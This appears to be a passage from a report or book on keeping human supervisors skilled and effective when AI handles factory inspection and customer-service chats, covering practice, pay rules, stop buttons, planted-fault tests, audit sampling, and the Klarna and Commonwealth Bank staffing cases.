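Operators who only monitor an automated process can lose the skills they need to control it themselves, a problem that existed long before factories used AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) warns that even an experienced operator may then control the process like a beginner, overshooting a new level and having to correct instead of reaching it smoothly with few adjustments. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because it happens just when something has gone wrong.

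Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting and seeing the result, and Bainbridge doubts that classroom lessons can replace that experience. In 1983, some people already feared that automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained through manual control, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

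Contact centres could face the same problem. If AI agents answer all the easy questions, new workers have nothing simple to learn from. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, suggests small teams in which beginners work beside experienced colleagues, according to TechTarget's *World leaders confront AI layoffs; more in store for contact centers*. Her advice is based on a forecast, not measured skill loss. At the software company where outages cut off the AI suggestions, some workers had become faster even without the tool. But they had taken part in every chat, whereas someone who supervises an AI agent may write very little.

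As machines become more reliable, operators get less practice at fixing faults. Suppose a robot has a certain fault once every 700 running hours. An operator with seven robots sees it about every 100 hours, or every two and a half 40-hour weeks. If engineers make the fault ten times rarer, she sees it about twice a year and may have forgotten how to fix it. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

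As one remedy, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impractical, they need a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basic behavior of the process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. The training should also cover general ways of finding faults, since a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

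In the housing cell, the operator could regularly move the arm out of an awkward position at low speed and restart the work. The inspector could judge some batches without the AI, and a chat worker could handle, from the first message, some of the requests the AI agent usually takes. This practice also shows whether skills are fading. If an inspector's accuracy without the AI falls from 94% to 88% in a year, she needs more practice. Checking 1,000 housings is enough to detect that drop.

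Bainbridge's argument draws on research with process operators, so a factory can't use it to determine how much practice its own staff need. The factory could give weekly practice to a randomly chosen half of its supervisors and compare how quickly both groups deal with the same simulated fault.

Berger and colleagues' correlational results suggest that people also need to find out whether their judgments were right. For example, an inspector could see each morning which of the previous day's overrides a precise measurement confirmed and which defects she let through.

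### Pay and targets

When workers are paid per chat, as at Taobao, taking over a chat costs them the pay for the other chats they could have handled in that time. Suppose a worker earns $1 per chat, whether or not she takes it over, and normally finishes one every four minutes. An eight-minute takeover then costs her $2.

Paying her usual $15 an hour for the eight minutes makes up the loss. A flat fee of $3 per takeover would reward her for taking over chats that were going well, because a four-minute takeover costs her only $1. With hourly pay, she could still make a takeover last longer than necessary, so someone should check a sample of takeovers.

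Alibaba did not vary pay in the Taobao experiment, so the argument for paid intervention time is based on this arithmetic, not on a measured effect. A firm can introduce paid intervention time in some teams first and compare how early workers take over in those teams and in the others.

A bad target can cancel out a fair pay rule. Workers will let faults pass if managers limit the number of stops, and will reverse correct verdicts to meet a quota for overrides.

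### Toyota's cord

Toyota is the best-known example of a company that gives ordinary workers the authority to stop production. Anyone on its assembly lines who notices a problem can pull a cord or press a button, which lights up a signal board called an *andon* and brings the team leader to help. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the work station. The idea goes back to Sakichi Toyoda's automatic loom, which stopped when a thread broke instead of weaving faulty cloth.

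The short delay probably makes people more willing to pull the cord. A worker who had to choose between passing a defect and stopping all her colleagues' work might well hesitate, but here she only has to ask for help.

It is hard to tell how much the cord itself improves quality. In 1984, Toyota and General Motors reopened a GM plant in Fremont, California, under Toyota's management and hired many of its former workers. Quality was soon far better than before. But Toyota had also changed the training, the teams and the design of the jobs, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the cord.

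A firm that copies the cord also has to send someone when a worker pulls it, because workers will soon stop pulling it if nobody comes. In the housing cell, a call button could hold the robot still at the end of its cycle while a technician comes to look. The supervisor of an AI agent needs something similar, because she can usually take over only one chat at a time, which doesn't help when the agent is giving every customer the same wrong answer. A button that pauses the agent on a whole type of request would let her stop the error at once and leave a team leader to decide when the agent may resume.

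### Planting known faults

A firm can plant errors to test whether supervisors still catch them. In the housing cell, an engineer could put a scratched housing on the line and have the screen show the verdict "good", as if the model had missed the scratch. At the chat desk, a colleague could play a customer while a test version of the AI agent quotes a rule that doesn't exist.

If the supervisor misses none of *n* planted faults, her true miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence, or roughly 3/*n*:

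| Planted faults, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The firm would need 473 faults to show that the miss rate is below 1% if one is missed, and 628 if two are missed. It should set the number of faults and the permitted misses in advance, because adding faults until the result looks good invalidates the test.

Few inspectors will do that well. Even with heatmaps, the Siemens workers missed 7% of the defective boards. The firm can more realistically use the test to see whether the miss rate has risen since launch. If it goes from 7% to 15%, misses among 300 planted faults rise from about 21 to 45, too large a change to blame on chance. The firm should plant several kinds of fault, since an inspector who finds every scratch may still overlook dents.

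The firm should also measure how quickly supervisors react. The share of faults caught within a limit, such as before the tenth bad housing or the fourth round of a chat, is a better measure than average detection time, which leaves out faults the supervisor never notices. For example, a supervisor who catches eight faults after two minutes each and misses two others still averages two minutes.

Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the failure rate of an automatic system, because operators then stop trusting it. A firm that plants faults should therefore tell supervisors about the practice, and let them know soon after each planted fault that it wasn't a real failure. The effect of planting faults also depends on how many occur naturally. Three planted defects a shift hardly change a line that already has 50, but still add up to 300 over 100 shifts. On a line with one natural defect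 a shift, the same three would quadruple the total and could make inspectors unusually alert.

Someone also has to remove every planted housing before it ships. The firm must never plant a fault that could hurt someone, so it should test dangerous robot movements in a simulator.

### Sampling finished cases

Planted faults cover only problems that someone has thought of. To find others, an auditor has to draw finished cases at random, including those that nobody flagged, and check each against a precise measurement or the company's records. If *p* is the expected error rate and *m* the acceptable margin, she needs about this many cases:

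*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

To estimate an error rate of 2% to within one percentage point, a supervisor needs to review about 750 chats. At four minutes each, that takes 50 hours, which an online shop could spread over three months at about 58 chats a week. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many chats.

Auditors also make mistakes. If an auditor wrongly faults 1% of the good chats, a true error rate of 2% looks like about 3%. A second person should therefore check every chat the auditor marks as wrong, and a few the auditor marks as right.

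Random samples often miss rare but serious errors. A sample of 750 chats has only a 7% chance of including an error that affects one chat in 10,000. For actions such as refunds, cancellations and password changes, software should compare every request with what the AI agent did and send any mismatch to a person.

### Scoring overrides

Bainbridge describes logs as a classic way to make operators pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An override log works better if the system records the AI's output, the person's change and the time, and the person adds only a reason. An auditor then scores each override, or a random sample of them, as correct or wrong.

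Suppose the inspection model judges 20,000 housings over 20 shifts and gets 1,000 of them wrong. The inspector overrides 1,180 verdicts, 800 correctly and 380 incorrectly, so 420 more verdicts are right than with the model alone. When a verdict can only be "good" or "defective", overrides raise accuracy whenever more than half of them are correct. If passing a defective housing is as serious as rejecting a good one, the log is therefore enough to tell whether an inspector's overrides do more good than harm.

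The log doesn't show the 200 wrong verdicts the inspector accepted. They are among the 18,820 verdicts she did not override, so a random sample of 750 of those would contain about eight errors. The firm needs this sample as well as the log, because a drop in overrides can mean either that the model has improved or that the inspector has stopped checking.

Together, the readings suggest what to change:

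| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| Overrides fall, supervisors catch as many planted faults as before, and finished cases contain fewer errors | Less supervision: review a smaller share of cases, then audit again |
| Overrides fall and supervisors miss more planted faults | More supervision: give each person fewer cases, and add practice and breaks |
| Most overrides are wrongful, and the AI makes few serious errors | Less supervision: send the reviewer only doubtful cases, and retrain her |
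| Supervisors catch the planted faults, but finished cases contain more errors | More supervision: find the new kind of error, review every case where it could occur, and add it to the planted faults |
| Serious errors exceed the limit, and supervisors can't catch them in time | Withdraw the system |

A firm should require more evidence to reduce supervision than to increase it. One serious error that nobody caught is reason enough to review more cases for a while. The firm should reduce supervision only after two good audits in a row of the same version of the AI.

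Withdrawing an AI agent may mean going back to the previous version or limiting the agent to fewer types of request. The firm can return all the work to people only if it still employs enough who know how to do it.

### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant for customer service in 2024. According to the announcement on the website of OpenAI, which supplied the model, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents with equal customer satisfaction. Klarna also claimed 25% fewer repeat enquiries and an average time per enquiry of under two minutes, down from 11 (FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*).

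A year later, Klarna was recruiting people again. In *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, Ivanova (2025) quotes the company's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality".

Klarna had measured quality, though, and its figures had looked good, possibly because the AI assistant finished the easy chats and left the hard ones to people. A technology writer who tested it found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him on to a person. If the assistant finished mainly easy chats, those would have been shorter anyway, and equal satisfaction on easier questions could hide a decline in quality. Assigning similar questions at random to the assistant or a person and comparing the results would have shown whether quality had declined.

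The number of agents whose work an AI does is an even less reliable measure. Klarna's first figures imply about 3,300 conversations a month per agent. Siemiatkowski later said the assistant handled 1.3 million "errands" a month, the work of about 800 people (OODA Loop), or about 1,600 errands per person. Klarna may count errands and conversations differently, but a staffing plan based on the second figure would need about twice as many people as one based on the first.

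Headlines about a reversal also exaggerated what Klarna had done. When Ivanova wrote, Klarna had taken on two freelance agents, was still not replacing employees who left, and described itself as "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski has since said the headlines were wrong. In November 2025, he said the assistant did the work of more than 850 employees and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025).

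In February 2026, Klarna's CEO again admitted that the company had focused too much on cost, and said that everyone who wants a human connection should get one (CX Foundation, 2026). The AI assistant now answers easy questions, while people Klarna recruits from its own customers provide what he calls a "VIP experience". CX Dive reports that he still plans to cut both headcount and outsourcing in the long term.

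### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of which it planned to replace with an AI voice bot that answers customers' calls (American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). The bank said the AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The union disputed this and took the case to the workplace tribunal, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The union said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone.

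The bank withdrew the 45 cuts within weeks. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It also apologised to the workers, who could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payout.

Both sides could have been right about the calls, because if customers called more often, staff could have had more calls to answer even with the bot taking 2,000 a week. Even without such growth, 2,000 calls seem too few to justify the cuts. If the 45 people each worked 35 hours a week, the bank was giving up 47 minutes of working time for every call the bot took, though it may also have been counting on future savings. The overtime was a better sign of how much work was left for staff than the number of calls the bot took.

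The bank continued to cut jobs after the reversal, announcing around 300 cuts in February 2026 and 120 more in April, although the union attributed only six of the 120 to automation (The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*). In May, its chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote that "some work will be done by smaller teams" (The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*). In July, Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* cited a Bloomberg report that a South African contractor had cut hundreds of jobs in the bank's chat service as AI took over more of the work.

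According to the bank's newer figure, about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were "resolved end-to-end in the messaging channel" (iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*). Before using a figure like this to plan staffing, a company should check the retrial rate, which is how often customers try again, including by phone or at a branch.

### How many companies have cut staff

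Job cuts because of AI still seem to be the exception in customer service. Gartner, a consultancy that sells advice on such decisions, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that 20% had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and served more customers (Gartner, 2025). But Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths* (2025) reports that over 80% of organisations in the same survey expected to cut agents.

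*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a later Gartner survey of 275 leaders in November 2026. It found that 21% had cut agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% of the workforce over 18 months. Another result was that 45% reported a hiring freeze, which can shrink a workforce without any dismissals, as at Klarna. The one-point rise in cuts since the earlier survey is too small to show a real change, since the margin of error would be about five points even for a perfectly random sample. Leaders were also describing their own organisations, and their answers may depend on what they count as a cut.

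Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. In the November survey, 7% of leaders had rehired after earlier cuts and 11% planned to. If all of the 7% had cut staff because of AI, a third of the organisations that made cuts for that reason have already rehired. But some may have cut staff for other reasons, and a company that dismissed 100 people and rehired five would still count as having rehired.

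Gartner analyst Kathy Ross says companies are rehiring because they cut staff based on what they expected from AI, not what it had achieved. These companies then have to recruit and train new people and rebuild the experience they lost. She advises reducing staff only after the AI has performed well for a sustained period.
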